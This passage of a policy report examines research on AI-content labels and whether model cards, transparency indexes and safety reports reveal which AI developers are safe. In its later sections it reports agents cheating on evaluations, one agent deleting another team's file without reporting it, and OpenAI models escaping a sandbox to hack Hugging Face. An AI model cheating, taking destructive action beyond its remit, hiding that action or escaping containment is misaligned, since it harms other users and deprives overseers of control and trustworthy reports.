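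This result depends on the mix of posts. Half the AI pictures in the experiment accompanied true claims, and Höltervennhoff and colleagues had to write those captions themselves because they could not find enough real examples on fact-checking sites. If nearly every realistic AI picture in a news feed accompanies a false claim, "labeled, so probably false" is a good rule and labels do more good than harm. The rule becomes less reliable as honest publishers start to illustrate their stories with AI.

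*The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports the same drawback in two larger experiments with a total of 11,044 people. Labels on AI images lowered people's belief in political news posts and their willingness to share them, even when the claims were true.

The Debrief's *New Research Finds AI Labels Can Backfire, Making Misinformation Seem More Credible* describes an experiment in which 433 people rated eight short science posts in the style of Weibo, a Chinese social network. A notice that the text was AI-generated made accurate posts less credible and false ones more credible. The researchers suggest that some people regard machines as objective. The result conflicts with the picture experiments, where labels lowered belief in false posts. It rests on eight posts and a fairly small group, so it shouldn't carry much weight until someone repeats the experiment,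 but it does suggest that results for pictures may not hold for text.

### Labels on arguments

There is little good evidence that labels also protect people from AI-written persuasion. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some participants were told that an expert AI model had written it, some that a human policy expert had, and some were told nothing about its author. The messages moved people's views by 9.74 percentage points on average. The labels didn't significantly change this effect, how accurate people thought the message was, or whether they would share it. Disbelief can't explain this, because 92% of those who saw a label believed it.

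Wang and colleagues similarly found that their label made readers a little less interested in the basic income proposal but hardly changed their support for it (0.02 points on a five-point scale, well within chance).

Readers rated labeled texts as less accurate in the British experiment but not in the American one. This may be because the British experiment used news from Wales, which readers had to take on trust, while the American one used arguments, which they could weigh without knowing who wrote them. But the labels also differed, and "expert AI model" sounds more impressive than "ChatGPT".

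A labeling law can therefore do more against some kinds of AI content than others. The fake video of the finance minister works only if viewers think the minister really spoke, so a label would make it much less effective. An AI-written essay urging people to move their savings abroad can be just as persuasive to a reader who knows AI wrote it.

Labels on news pictures may have even less effect on what people do. Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025), in *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, showed 2,870 British adults the same article with either a news agency photograph or a matching AI image, with or without a credit or label, and offered them the outlet's newsletter. Average demand for the newsletter changed little. Many participants couldn't correctly recall where the picture had come from. Those who believed it was AI-made wanted the newsletter less, even when the photograph was real,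 so a mistaken belief about origin reduced demand more than an accurate label did.

### What a missing label seems to mean

Worries about unlabeled content come from research on fact-checking. In 2020, Gordon Pennycook and colleagues published experiments in which they attached warnings to some false news headlines but not others. In the first, with 5,271 people, warnings made headlines less credible, but headlines without warnings became more credible than when no headlines had warnings. Pennycook and colleagues called this the implied truth effect, since readers seem to assume that a headline without a warning has passed a check. On a scale from 0 to 1, as Pawelczyk and colleagues restate the results, warnings lowered a headline's credibility by about 0.032, while headlines without warnings gained about 0.011.

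The equivalent for AI is implied authenticity, the inference that an unlabeled item is genuine because other items carry labels. Pawelczyk and colleagues tested it by labeling only three of the six AI pictures that each person in the label groups saw. Belief in the unlabeled pictures rose by 0.019 on the same scale, about a fifth of the 0.09 drop for labeled pictures. Most of the rise seems to have come from genuine photographs, for which belief rose by 0.024. Belief in unlabeled AI pictures rose by 0.011, which could be chance, and the sample was too small to tell whether the two increases differ.

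*The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* also found that partial labeling made unlabeled content seem more authentic. Höltervennhoff and colleagues found a version of this effect that may be worse in practice, in which people became more likely to believe false claims shown with human-made pictures. Those pictures don't need an AI label, so the problem would remain even with perfect compliance.

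Other researchers found little or no spillover. Höltervennhoff and colleagues note that an earlier experiment on AI-labeled headlines detected none. *It Works When It Works* reports two online experiments with political images, in which the total effect on unlabeled AI images was close to zero. The paper attributes this to two reactions that cancel out. Labels elsewhere make an unlabeled picture look more human-made, but they also remind people that fakes are around and make them warier of everything. If so, the net effect on a real platform could go either way, depending on which reaction fades first.

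Without a label, viewers are also probably more likely to assume a human made an AI picture if it is appealing than if it is ugly. In 2024, more than 11,000 readers of a blog tried to sort 50 pictures into human-made and AI-made, and the median reader got 60% right. *Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) reanalyzed the answers and found that people were 22 percentage points more likely to call a picture human-made if it was their favorite, after allowing for differences between people and between pictures. This held for AI-made favorites too. The finding is a correlation among volunteers who enjoy such puzzles, and they may have liked the pictures more because they thought a human had made them.

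### What a careful reader should conclude

Trusting unlabeled pictures a bit more can be reasonable. In the German experiment, half the pictures were AI-made or altered, but only a third of the unlabeled ones were, because three of the six AI-made or altered pictures carried labels. A participant who knew this should have trusted the unlabeled pictures more, and by more than 0.019. Pennycook and colleagues made the same point with a formal model, in which perfectly rational readers show an implied truth effect.

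How much more trust an unlabeled picture deserves depends on how often fakes carry labels. Suppose genuine photographs are never labeled, and a viewer thinks a shocking picture is 20% likely to be an AI fake and 80% likely to be a genuine photograph. She then notices that it has no label.

| Share of AI fakes that carry a label | Chance that this unlabeled picture is an AI fake |
|---|---|
| 0% | 20% |
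| 10% | 18% |
| 33% | 14% |
| 50% | 11% |
| 90% | 2% |

The 33% row is close to the result of an audit of Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube by Rijsbosch and colleagues, described in *Unspectacular Feed* (LeeYouk, 2026). A third of the deepfakes that experts had identified carried a platform's label. On those figures, a missing label should reassure the viewer only slightly, lowering their estimate from 20% to 14%.

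Even that is too generous if she suspects deliberate deception, because people who skip labels on purpose belong near the top of the table. A missing label can count slightly against a post, as in the earlier example of 100 posts.

The experiments also allow a rough estimate of when partial labeling does more harm than good. In the German figures, belief falls by 0.091 for a labeled AI picture and rises by 0.019 for an unlabeled one, so average belief in AI pictures falls only if more than about 17% of them are labeled. With Pennycook's figures for headlines, the break-even point is about 26%. Both estimates hold only if the spillover stays the same size however many labels people see, which is unlikely, and they ignore the benefit to genuine photographs. A platform that labels a third of its fakes probably still reduces average belief in them. But people who know how to avoid labels may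 have almost none of their pictures labeled, and labeling everyone else's could make theirs slightly more believable.

One remedy is to mark genuine items too. In Pennycook's second experiment, with 1,568 people, adding a "verified" tag to some true headlines removed the implied truth effect, because a missing tag now plainly meant that nobody had checked the headline. YouTube has begun something similar for video. Höltervennhoff and colleagues describe its "Captured with a camera" notice, which appears when signed metadata confirms the recording. Few cameras attach such metadata, so a missing notice isn't yet a reason to distrust a video.

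### Three things called label fatigue

Label fatigue is a decline in attention to labels as they become frequent or uninformative. It includes three problems. Habituation means people respond less to something they have seen many times. Overload happens when there is too much to read at once, so people skip it. Loss of meaning happens when a label is applied to so many things that it no longer helps anyone tell them apart. A different icon might reduce habituation, and a shorter notice might reduce overload. Neither would fix a label that has lost its meaning, because even an attentive reader would be right to ignore it.

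The best evidence on habituation comes from computer security. In a study published in 2018, Anthony Vance and colleagues scanned people's brains and tracked their eyes as they looked at security warnings over a five-day workweek. Attention fell with repetition and recovered only partly between days. In a three-week experiment on people's own phones, users heeded privacy warnings less and less as they installed apps. Warnings that kept changing their appearance lost much less of their effect.

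Repeated warnings can still work. In 2013, Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt examined more than 25 million warnings shown by the Chrome and Firefox browsers. People clicked through 9% to 23% of phishing warnings in both browsers and of malware warnings in Chrome, and less than 9% of malware warnings in Firefox. They clicked through 33% of warnings about a website's security certificate in Firefox and 70% in Chrome. Certificate warnings often appear on harmless sites with a technical fault, so many users had probably learned that they meant little. Firefox also remembered by default which sites a user had accepted, so its users saw fewer repeats.

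Overload has had less attention. *Examining the Impact of Label Detail and Content Stakes on User Perceptions* (2025) is the most relevant test here.

In that experiment, 105 people rated AI-made images with a basic, a moderate or a very detailed label. They found more detailed labels clearer and more trustworthy, and the added detail didn't reduce their engagement with the post. This suggests that one long label isn't too much to read, but the experiment didn't test a feed full of them. LeeYouk also describes an experiment on news articles in which detailed disclosures led readers to check sources more but to trust and subscribe less, even though they had said they preferred detail.

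Labels mean less when too many posts carry them. Suppose two of 100 posts are deceptive and a platform's software labels both. If it labels ten posts in all, a labeled post has a 20% chance of being deceptive, but if it labels 80, the chance falls to 2.5%, barely above the 2% chance for any post.

### Proposition 65

California's Proposition 65, which voters passed in 1986, is the usual example of a warning that lost its meaning. It requires businesses with ten or more employees to warn people before exposing them to any of about 900 chemicals that the state lists as causing cancer or reproductive harm. The signs hang in hotels, parking garages and restaurants.

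Businesses post so many warnings because of the penalties. A business that fails to warn can owe up to $2,500 per violation per day, and private citizens can sue and keep a share. A business can skip the sign only if it can show that the exposure is small enough, which for cancer means no more than one extra case per 100,000 people exposed over a lifetime. If a hotel sees a 1% chance of paying the maximum penalty for a year without a sign, its expected penalty is about $9,000, while a needless sign might cost it $30.

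As a result, similar wording can appear on a product with a lifetime cancer risk of two in 100,000 and on one with a risk of one in 100, 500 times higher. In 2018 a Los Angeles judge ruled that coffee sellers had to warn about acrylamide, a chemical that forms when beans roast, and the state exempted coffee the following year. Shoppers who ignore the signs may have understood how little information they give. It's hard to measure how much less attention people now pay to the signs, because the law covered the whole state at once and left no comparison group within it.

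The law may have worked better on manufacturers. In interviews published in 2025 by researchers at the Silent Spring Institute and the University of California, Berkeley, 78% of 32 manufacturers and retailers said the law had led them to reformulate products. Companies have a reason to say so, but the finding fits the earlier evidence from Chile's food labels.

AI labeling rules share some of these incentives. Article 50 penalizes a missing label on a deepfake but not a needless label. China's rules, in force since September 2025, do penalize people who label human-made content as AI, according to Pawelczyk and colleagues. Creators elsewhere still have a reason not to over-label, because an AI label, unlike a sign in a parking garage, can reduce their sales. Automatic labels pose a greater risk of over-labeling. Meta replaced its "Made with AI" label with "AI info" after users complained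 that it had wrongly flagged their photographs. A media artist told LeeYouk about another artist who faced a backlash over an animation that used AI only to adjust its colors. If the same label covers that animation and a fabricated air strike, viewers can't learn much from it.

### Whether AI labels wear out

The claim that people will stop noticing AI labels still rests mostly on analogy. In *AI Disclosure Labels Risk Becoming Digital Background Noise*, Irfan (2026) bases the argument on cookie banners, which many people now accept without reading. None of the AI experiments described above lasted beyond a short session. Wittenberg and colleagues showed each person one post and say their design can't reveal what repeated exposure does. Wang and colleagues note the same limit. Höltervennhoff and colleagues showed 12 labels in about ten minutes, more than most, but didn't set out to measure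 whether the last label worked less well than the first.

The analogy could be too optimistic as well as too pessimistic. A browser warning blocks the page until the user acts, while an AI label usually sits beside a picture, so people may overlook it more easily. Some of Wittenberg's participants said they missed the label at first, even though they were looking at a single post. Attention in the laboratory is also a poor guide to attention in everyday use. Mitrevska, Donat and colleagues (2026), in *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation*, recorded brain activity and eye movements in 30 people and found that labels on faces drew early attention, but their participants had little else to look at. The same equipment could measure habituation if researchers brought people back over several weeks.

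Familiarity with generative AI may also change what a label means to people who do notice it. Wang and colleagues gave half their readers a short explanation of generative AI before the article. For those readers, the label lowered perceived accuracy by only about 0.08 points, compared with about 0.24 for the rest. Both groups had seen one label, so label fatigue doesn't explain the difference. The result suggests that as people get used to the technology, labels could cast less doubt on accurate AI content, but might also raise less suspicion of fakes.

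Irfan proposes that regulators require platforms to test users and publish the share who can correctly explain a label and the share who wrongly conclude that unlabeled content is authentic. Platforms would repeat the test whenever they redesign their feeds.

### Marks that work without viewers

Defenders of labeling can reply that software also reads labels, and that it can read a machine-readable mark on the ten-thousandth file as well as on the first. Suppose a newspaper's picture desk receives 2,000 pictures on the night of a flood and 300 of them contain AI marks. A program can set those aside in seconds, leaving the editors 1,700 to check. An archivist can store the mark with the file, so that a historian in 2060 doesn't have to work out which pictures of the flood came from a generator. A viewer could choose once to hide or blur AI images instead of reading each label. LeeYouk built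 a prototype feed that blurs the parts of a picture that the creator has disclosed as AI-made and overlays the creator's explanation. The 15 viewers who tried it used the disclosures to judge posts, though liking a disclosure didn't always make them trust what the picture showed.

The reply works well for hidden marks if they survive uploading and the newsroom's software can read them. It is much weaker for visible icons, which software doesn't need if the hidden mark is there. It also doesn't help the picture desk with deliberate fakes, most of which will be among the 1,700.

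## Whether model cards and safety reports tell safe developers from unsafe ones

A leading AI developer can't go unnoticed the way someone who posts an unlabeled picture can. So if unraveling works anywhere in AI, it should work for safety frameworks and for model cards (also called system cards), in which a developer describes a model's abilities, tests, risks and safeguards.

### What developers publish by choice

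*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a developer reveals how much data it trained its main model on, how much energy the training used, and which outsiders tested the model for risks. The average score was 40.7, down from 58 in 2024.

| Developer | Score out of 100 | Share of the five risk questions met |
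|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | 100% |
| Writer | 72 | 40% |
| AI21 Labs | 66 | 60% |
| Anthropic | 46 | 60% |
| Google | 41 | 20% |
| Amazon | 39 | 40% |
| OpenAI | 35 | 60% |
| DeepSeek | 32 | 20% |
| Meta | 31 | 20% |
| Alibaba | 26 | 0% |
| Mistral | 18 | 0% |
| Midjourney | 14 | 0% |
| xAI | 14 | 0% |

The fall from 58 exaggerates how far developers retreated, because the questions got harder. Wan and colleagues wrote 55 new ones, changed 36 and kept nine. A developer used to earn a point for describing its model's abilities as vaguely as "text generation", but now it has to list the abilities it specifically trained for. The mix of companies also changed. In 2024, 14 companies sent in their own reports. In 2025, only seven of the 23 that the researchers contacted did so, and the researchers compiled reports on six others from public sources. The seven that sent in reports average 54, and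 the other six average 25. Some of the retreat was real, though. AI21 Labs published its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025.

The score also partly measures how much effort a company puts into responding to the evaluators. Wan and colleagues sent every company its provisional score, and the replies raised the average by nearly ten points.

The companies that declined to take part include Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia. The unraveling argument implies that readers should assume the worst of them, but their reasons were mundane. One company's team was too busy, and another didn't see itself as an AI developer. A third thought this kind of transparency inappropriate for companies that sell to businesses, even though the three top scorers all sell mainly to businesses. A bank that builds a product on a model takes on some of the model's risks, so it asks where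 the training data came from, unlike someone using a chatbot to plan a holiday. The high scores may therefore reflect a developer's customers more than its safety.

The largest American developers scored in the middle, with Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Meta between 31 and 46. All five belong to an industry safety body called the Frontier Model Forum, but Wan and colleagues found no evidence that it coordinates what its members disclose. They suggest that big companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low score but gain little from a very high one. Training data is the clearest example, because a developer that names its sources gives copyright lawyers and competitors information they can use.

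Suppose, as an invented example, that a developer loses 1 unit for each point it scores, through legal risk and exposed secrets, and another 40 through bad press if it scores below 30. It loses 40 in total by scoring 0, 30 by scoring 30, and more than 30 by scoring anything higher. Every developer picks 30, however safe its models are, so readers can't tell from the scores which developers are safer.

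The risk questions separate the big companies better than the totals do. Anthropic and OpenAI each met three of the five, while Google and Meta each met one. Twelve of the 13 developers published tests of what their models can do, but only four (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) tested for risks before release and published the results with the model. Developers have an incentive to publish good ability scores, which help sell the model, and to withhold bad risk scores, which could turn up in a lawsuit.

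### What European law made them publish

Nobody could enforce the EU's duty to publish a summary of training data during its first year. The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Five days later, the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin published a count of the summaries in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026).

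The researchers found 39 summaries and judged that about 20 were missing, not counting older models with a 2027 deadline. So roughly two thirds of the models that needed a summary had one. Only one of the 39, from MiniMax, came from a Chinese provider, although DeepSeek, Alibaba and others had recently released models. Even so, the law seems to have produced documents that most developers would not have written otherwise. On the transparency index, eight of 13 developers had met none of the five criteria on the size, makeup and accessibility of their training data.

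The summaries gave little detail. The lab graded 38 of them, mostly C for transparency and C- to D for usefulness. No provider listed the websites its software had copied, which the official template calls for. Most providers named Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, without giving the version, so an author can't tell whether it included their site. Others wrote that they "may" filter illegal content, so readers can't tell whether they did.

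Some of the differences between summaries are informative. Anthropic and Mistral publish a separate summary for each model, while Google covers whole families in one document. xAI's summary for its Grok models has a section on removing illegal content that doesn't mention child sexual abuse material, even though the press had reported on that problem with Grok. Readers can notice this gap because the template has a heading for illegal content removal. Omissions from model cards are harder to see because the cards have no shared template.

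A missing summary can still have an innocent explanation. OpenAI published one for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol. The lab points out that if Luna is the base model for Sol, OpenAI may not have to publish a second one. The count of 20 is also provisional, because the researchers found the pages of Google, Anthropic and Mistral almost by accident and could have missed others.

### Late and disputed reports

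Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro as an "experimental" model in late March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later. The company had promised the White House in 2023 to publish reports on its significant new models. In its defense, Google said fuller documentation would come once the model left the experimental stage. The first card was short, and critics complained that it contained little about tests for dangerous abilities. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking a separate international pledge.

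For three weeks after Google made its model available, readers couldn't tell whether the safety report was missing because of a slow legal department or a bad test result. Nobody has shown that Google was hiding anything, but people were already using the model. California's SB 53 now requires the report no later than release. The law does not count access that a developer gives mainly for testing as a release, so an "experimental" launch could still lead to a dispute over whether a report was due.

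The first public allegation that a company broke SB 53 came in February 2026, a month after the law took effect. OpenAI had just released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, the first to reach the "high" cybersecurity level in its safety framework. According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), the framework requires extra safeguards at that level against misbehavior by the model, such as deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. A watchdog group, the Midas Project, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards.

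OpenAI replied that the safeguards apply only when a model combines high cybersecurity ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone for long periods. It believed the model lacked this autonomy. The company conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified the point in the safety report published with the model. It also acknowledged that it has no definitive test for long-range autonomy, so it relied on substitute tests and its own experts' judgment.

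The critics disputed both points. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, read the documents and found the wording clear. The Midas Project noted that an earlier and weaker OpenAI model had topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. The state attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

Anyone can judge the argument over wording by reading the framework, and OpenAI's position looks weak because it explained its interpretation only in the report released with the model. The argument over autonomy is harder for outsiders to judge because it depends on tests and expert opinions inside the company. Without a published framework, though, the Midas Project would have had nothing to compare with the release.

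The case may also lead developers to make vaguer promises, because the public can more easily see a breach of "we will not release a model at this level without these five safeguards" than a breach of "we will apply appropriate safeguards."

### Whether openness goes with safety

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) uses a panel of experts to grade developers on safety itself. The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI. The July 2026 edition covers nine companies, eight of which are also in the transparency index. The table sets the two indexes side by side, and its last column shows which companies had signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI by December 2025. Signing that code, which is separate from the code on marking AI content, is one way to show compliance with the AI Act's duties for such models.

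| Developer | Transparency index, 2025 (out of 100) | Safety index, July 2026 (out of 4.3) | EU general-purpose AI code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 46 | 2.66 (C+) | Signed |
| OpenAI | 35 | 2.28 (C) | Signed |
| Google | 41 | 2.01 (C) | Signed |
| Meta | 31 | 1.32 (D+) | Not signed |
| Alibaba | 26 | 0.87 (D-) | Not signed |
| xAI | 14 | 0.65 (F) | Signed in part |
| DeepSeek | 32 | 0.47 (F) | Not signed |
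| Mistral | 18 | 0.33 (F) | Signed |

The two rankings are similar. Their rank correlation, which is 1 when two orders match exactly and about 0 when they are unrelated, is 0.79. The safety grades partly measure disclosure, though, so this similarity supports the theory less than it seems to. Ten of the 37 indicators are about information sharing. Removing them doesn't change the order of the eight companies, but the remaining grades also depend heavily on documents. A developer that hasn't published a safety framework can hardly earn a good grade for one. As eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautions, the scores don't certify how safely a model performs.

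A better test needs a measure of conduct that doesn't depend on what developers publish. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the security startup Gray Swan in December 2026, comes closer to this. Gray Swan's researchers write their own tests, run them on released models, and keep the test items private so that developers can't train on them. One benchmark measures how often an AI agent cheats on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store, deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it.

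| Model | Share of runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Four models with downloadable weights | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

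xAI fits the theory well. It tied for last on transparency, met none of the risk questions, and its agent cheated in half of its runs. Google does not fit. It scored higher on transparency than OpenAI, yet its best model here cheated ten times as often as OpenAI's, and its worst did worse than Grok. The gap between Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 3.8 Flash is larger than most gaps between companies. A company-wide framework can't tell a buyer which of two Google models to avoid, although a model card could, if it reported a test like this one.

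These comparisons are loose. The transparency index looked at models from early 2025, such as Claude 4 and Grok 3, while Gray Swan tested models released much later, so comparing the two shows at best whether a company's habits last. Gray Swan ran 25 scenarios, and its margin of error is wide, with a plausible range of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5. The results are too imprecise to rank models with similar scores, but the difference between 0.8% and 50.9% is too large to be explained by the margin of error.

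Cheating is also only one kind of danger. According to Faisal, Google's newest models were among the strongest against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document to hijack an agent. Unraveling requires that readers can rank products from worst to best, as they can rank salad dressings by fat. They may not be able to rank developers this way, because a model can be safer than its competitors in one respect and more dangerous in another.

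Another outside tester, the UK's AI Security Institute, reported in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that it found cheating in all of its capability evaluations. In its hacking exercises, all five models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke the rules, and GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of its runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. That rate is far higher than those of OpenAI's newest models in Gray Swan's test, but GPT-5.4 is older and the tasks are different.

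### What a signature on the code means

Of the four full signatories of the general-purpose code in the table, three took the top three places for safety and the fourth, Mistral, came last. The safety index gave Mistral an F in five areas and a D- for information sharing. Among these four companies, signing the code was therefore not a reliable sign of safety.

Mistral may be less reckless than its grades suggest. The code's chapter on severe risks applies only to the most capable models, so a company with weaker ones can sign without taking on much extra work, and may also have fewer dangerous abilities to test for. Signatories also send some documents to the AI Office that the graders never see. Mistral's training-data summaries are more specific than Google's in that they cover each model separately, but the AI Accountability Lab found that they don't identify the software Mistral uses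 to collect web pages. None of this makes Mistral safe, but it does mean that the F partly reflects how little the company publishes.

xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security and left out those on transparency and copyright. Its choice is hard to square with the index, where it earned a D- for risk assessment and a D for its safety framework. It might have signed that chapter because it expected to have to do the work anyway, or because it preferred promises about safety to promises about publishing. Either way, the chapter it signed told readers little about how its models would behave.

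Wan and colleagues found that signatories scored 11 points higher than non-signatories on the transparency index, counting xAI as a signatory. Most of that gap comes from IBM, without which signatories average 38 and the others 34. The code was too new to have caused much of the difference, and companies that already published a lot gave up less by signing.

### What the documents leave out

Model cards and safety reports cover released models far better than the ones a company uses internally, which may be more capable. In July 2026, OpenAI models, including one it had not released, escaped from an internal hacking test and broke into Hugging Face's systems. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that SB 53 did not require a report because the law covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and excludes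 safety evaluations of this kind. According to the California Assembly analysis, legislators had narrowed some categories of reportable incident to those that result in harm. When the law does require a report, it goes to the state and not to the public.

OpenAI disclosed its role days after Hugging Face announced the breach. At the time, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers that had publicly admitted such failures, and KQED sensibly warned against drawing conclusions from the others' silence. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had also hacked another company during testing, and *The Indian Express* reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three. A reader who assumed in July that only the companies that disclosed failures had them would have rated the more open developers as less safe.

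A company that already discloses might want a mandate that makes its competitors do the same. In August 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, OpenAI asked the state to extend SB 53 to models still in training. OpenAI may have been sincere, but it also had a commercial interest, since it had already taken on the burden of disclosure and its competitors had not.

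Redactions are another gap. SB 53 lets large developers redact passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the full text for five years. Readers therefore know that something is missing, but they can't tell whether a developer is hiding a trade secret or an alarming test result. Security is sometimes a weaker reason for withholding information than it sounds. Eight of the 13 developers in the transparency index disclosed how they protect their models from theft, including Anthropic and Google, which cite security when they decline to answer other questions.

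Developers also choose their own tests, and having to publish the results gives them some reason not to look thoroughly for problems. Of the 13 developers, only IBM published enough code and prompts for outsiders to repeat its risk tests. None revealed how far its training data overlapped with the tests of its model's abilities, so a reader can't tell whether a model solved a problem or remembered the answer. If an agent cheats by finding a shortcut through a hacking exercise, the developer can honestly publish a score that overstates what the model can do. And if the shortcut is itself the dangerous behavior, a table of scores may not show it.

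Employees can fill some of these gaps. As Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* describes, SB 53 requires channels for whistleblowers, bans retaliation against them and lets them sue. But the legislature dropped the protection for contractors, whom developers often hire to probe their models.

### The argument for publishing first

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an earlier and stricter California bill, in 2024 and then asked a group of experts what the state should do. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley led the group. Its June 2025 report recommended that California begin with transparency, and SB 53 followed that advice.

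The group reasoned that lawmakers didn't yet know which safety measures work, so a law that fixed particular tests could lock in the wrong ones, while a duty to publish would produce evidence for better rules later. It cited the tobacco industry, whose own research had shown the harm from smoking long before the public accepted it. It also argued that governments should "trust but verify", and it recommended outside evaluation, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. Because the group never proposed relying on publishing alone, it's unfair to blame it for SB 53's lack of an audit requirement.

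There is some evidence that pressure to publish changes companies. An earlier study found that 11 of 16 companies that had promised the White House to secure their models against theft had published nothing about it by the end of 2024. A year later, eight of the 13 companies in the transparency index had published something, partly in response to the index's questions. The two lists of companies differ, so the comparison is rough. Google also added harmful manipulation to its safety framework, which Wan and colleagues connect to the EU code's naming of manipulation as a severe risk. Both changes are to documents, though Google's also commits it to look for a risk it hadn't listed before.

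The opposing view is that the documents record intentions, which developers can easily change. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the safety index reviewers found Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development. They did so while their models were getting more powerful, which is when such commitments begin to matter. SB 53 requires a developer to publish and justify a material change to its framework, but it doesn't prevent the change.

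Both sides can cite this episode as evidence. The reviewers noticed the retreat because the pledges were public, which is what transparency is supposed to achieve. But all four companies retreated, so the retreat didn't help readers tell them apart, and customers who wanted a developer with a firm commitment to pause had fewer to choose from. Publishing would have done more if some readers had been able to make the change expensive, as shoppers did with Chilean cereal. Insurers and large business customers could perhaps do the same, but there is little sign so far that they do.

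The documents therefore make it easier to identify developers that publish almost nothing than to rank those that publish a lot. A hospital choosing a supplier can use them to rule out a few companies quickly, but they won't help much with choosing between Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which is the decision most hospitals face.

### What outside audits would add

An auditor with access to a developer's records could settle questions that readers can't. In the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, an auditor could have read the internal test results on autonomy and checked when OpenAI adopted its interpretation of the framework. Auditors could also read redacted passages and inspect unreleased models. Gray Swan tests models from the outside, so it can do none of this, but it needs no cooperation from the developer and can find behavior that the developer never looked for.

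A clean audit is more informative when reckless developers are less likely to get one. Suppose two of ten developers are reckless, so a reader initially puts the chance that any one of them is reckless at 20%. Two hypothetical auditors each pass 95% of careful developers, but the strict one passes 30% of reckless developers and the lenient one passes 90%.

| | Strict auditor | Lenient auditor |
|---|---|---|
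| Chance that a developer that passed is reckless | 7% | 19% |
| Chance that a developer that failed is reckless | 78% | 33% |

A pass from the lenient auditor leaves the reader almost where they started, even though all ten developers have paid for an audit.

Auditors that a company chooses and pays have the same reason to be lenient as bond rating agencies. In a study published in 2013, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues tested a remedy on polluting factories in Gujarat, India. Plants there normally hired their own auditors, who often reported pollution just under the legal limit when the true figure was above it. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other engineers repeat some of the measurements. Auditors in this group were 80% less likely to pass a plant that was over the limit, and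 the plants then cut their pollution.

Frontier AI is harder to audit than pollution. A second engineer can check a pollution reading, but a finding of "no long-range autonomy" depends on which substitute test an expert trusts. Few people can audit a frontier model, and many of them have worked for the developers or sell them services. Gray Swan, for example, sells private evaluations to AI developers, though Faisal reports that the company pays for its public tests and has a written policy on conflicts of interest. Assigning auditors at random and paying them centrally would still remove the most obvious pressure on them, and repeating a sample of their tests would show which auditors are careless.

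The scope of the audit matters as much as who pays for it. If the auditors that Illinois will require are allowed to check only whether a developer followed its own framework, they will have to fail a careful developer that missed an ambitious target while passing a careless one that promised very little.

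## Reaching actors that no disclosure rule binds

An auditor can inspect a frontier developer because the developer has an office, keeps records and wants to stay in business. A fraudster who phones a bank in a customer's cloned voice gives an auditor none of these ways to reach him, and he won't disclose that the voice is fake. Foreign influence campaigns, makers of abusive sexual images and people who run downloaded models at home are about as hard to reach. Some of them ignore a duty to label, while others, such as the private individuals whom Article 50 doesn't cover, have no such duty.

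A label would stop some of these actors but have little effect on others. The legislative analysis *AB 2713 (Wicks)* (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2026) describes a company that lost $25.6 million in Hong Kong after a video call in which everyone except the victim was a deepfake. That fraud works only if the victim believes the call is real. But a fake nude of a schoolgirl humiliates her even if it is labeled "AI-generated". The same analysis cites more than 200 million visits in the first half of 2024 to "nudify" sites, which turn photographs of clothed people into fake nudes.

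### What exposed two influence campaigns

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (8 October 2026) describes two groups of ChatGPT accounts, one Russian and one Iranian, that the company had banned. OpenAI rated them 5 and 4 on a six-point impact scale, where most campaigns score 1 or 2.

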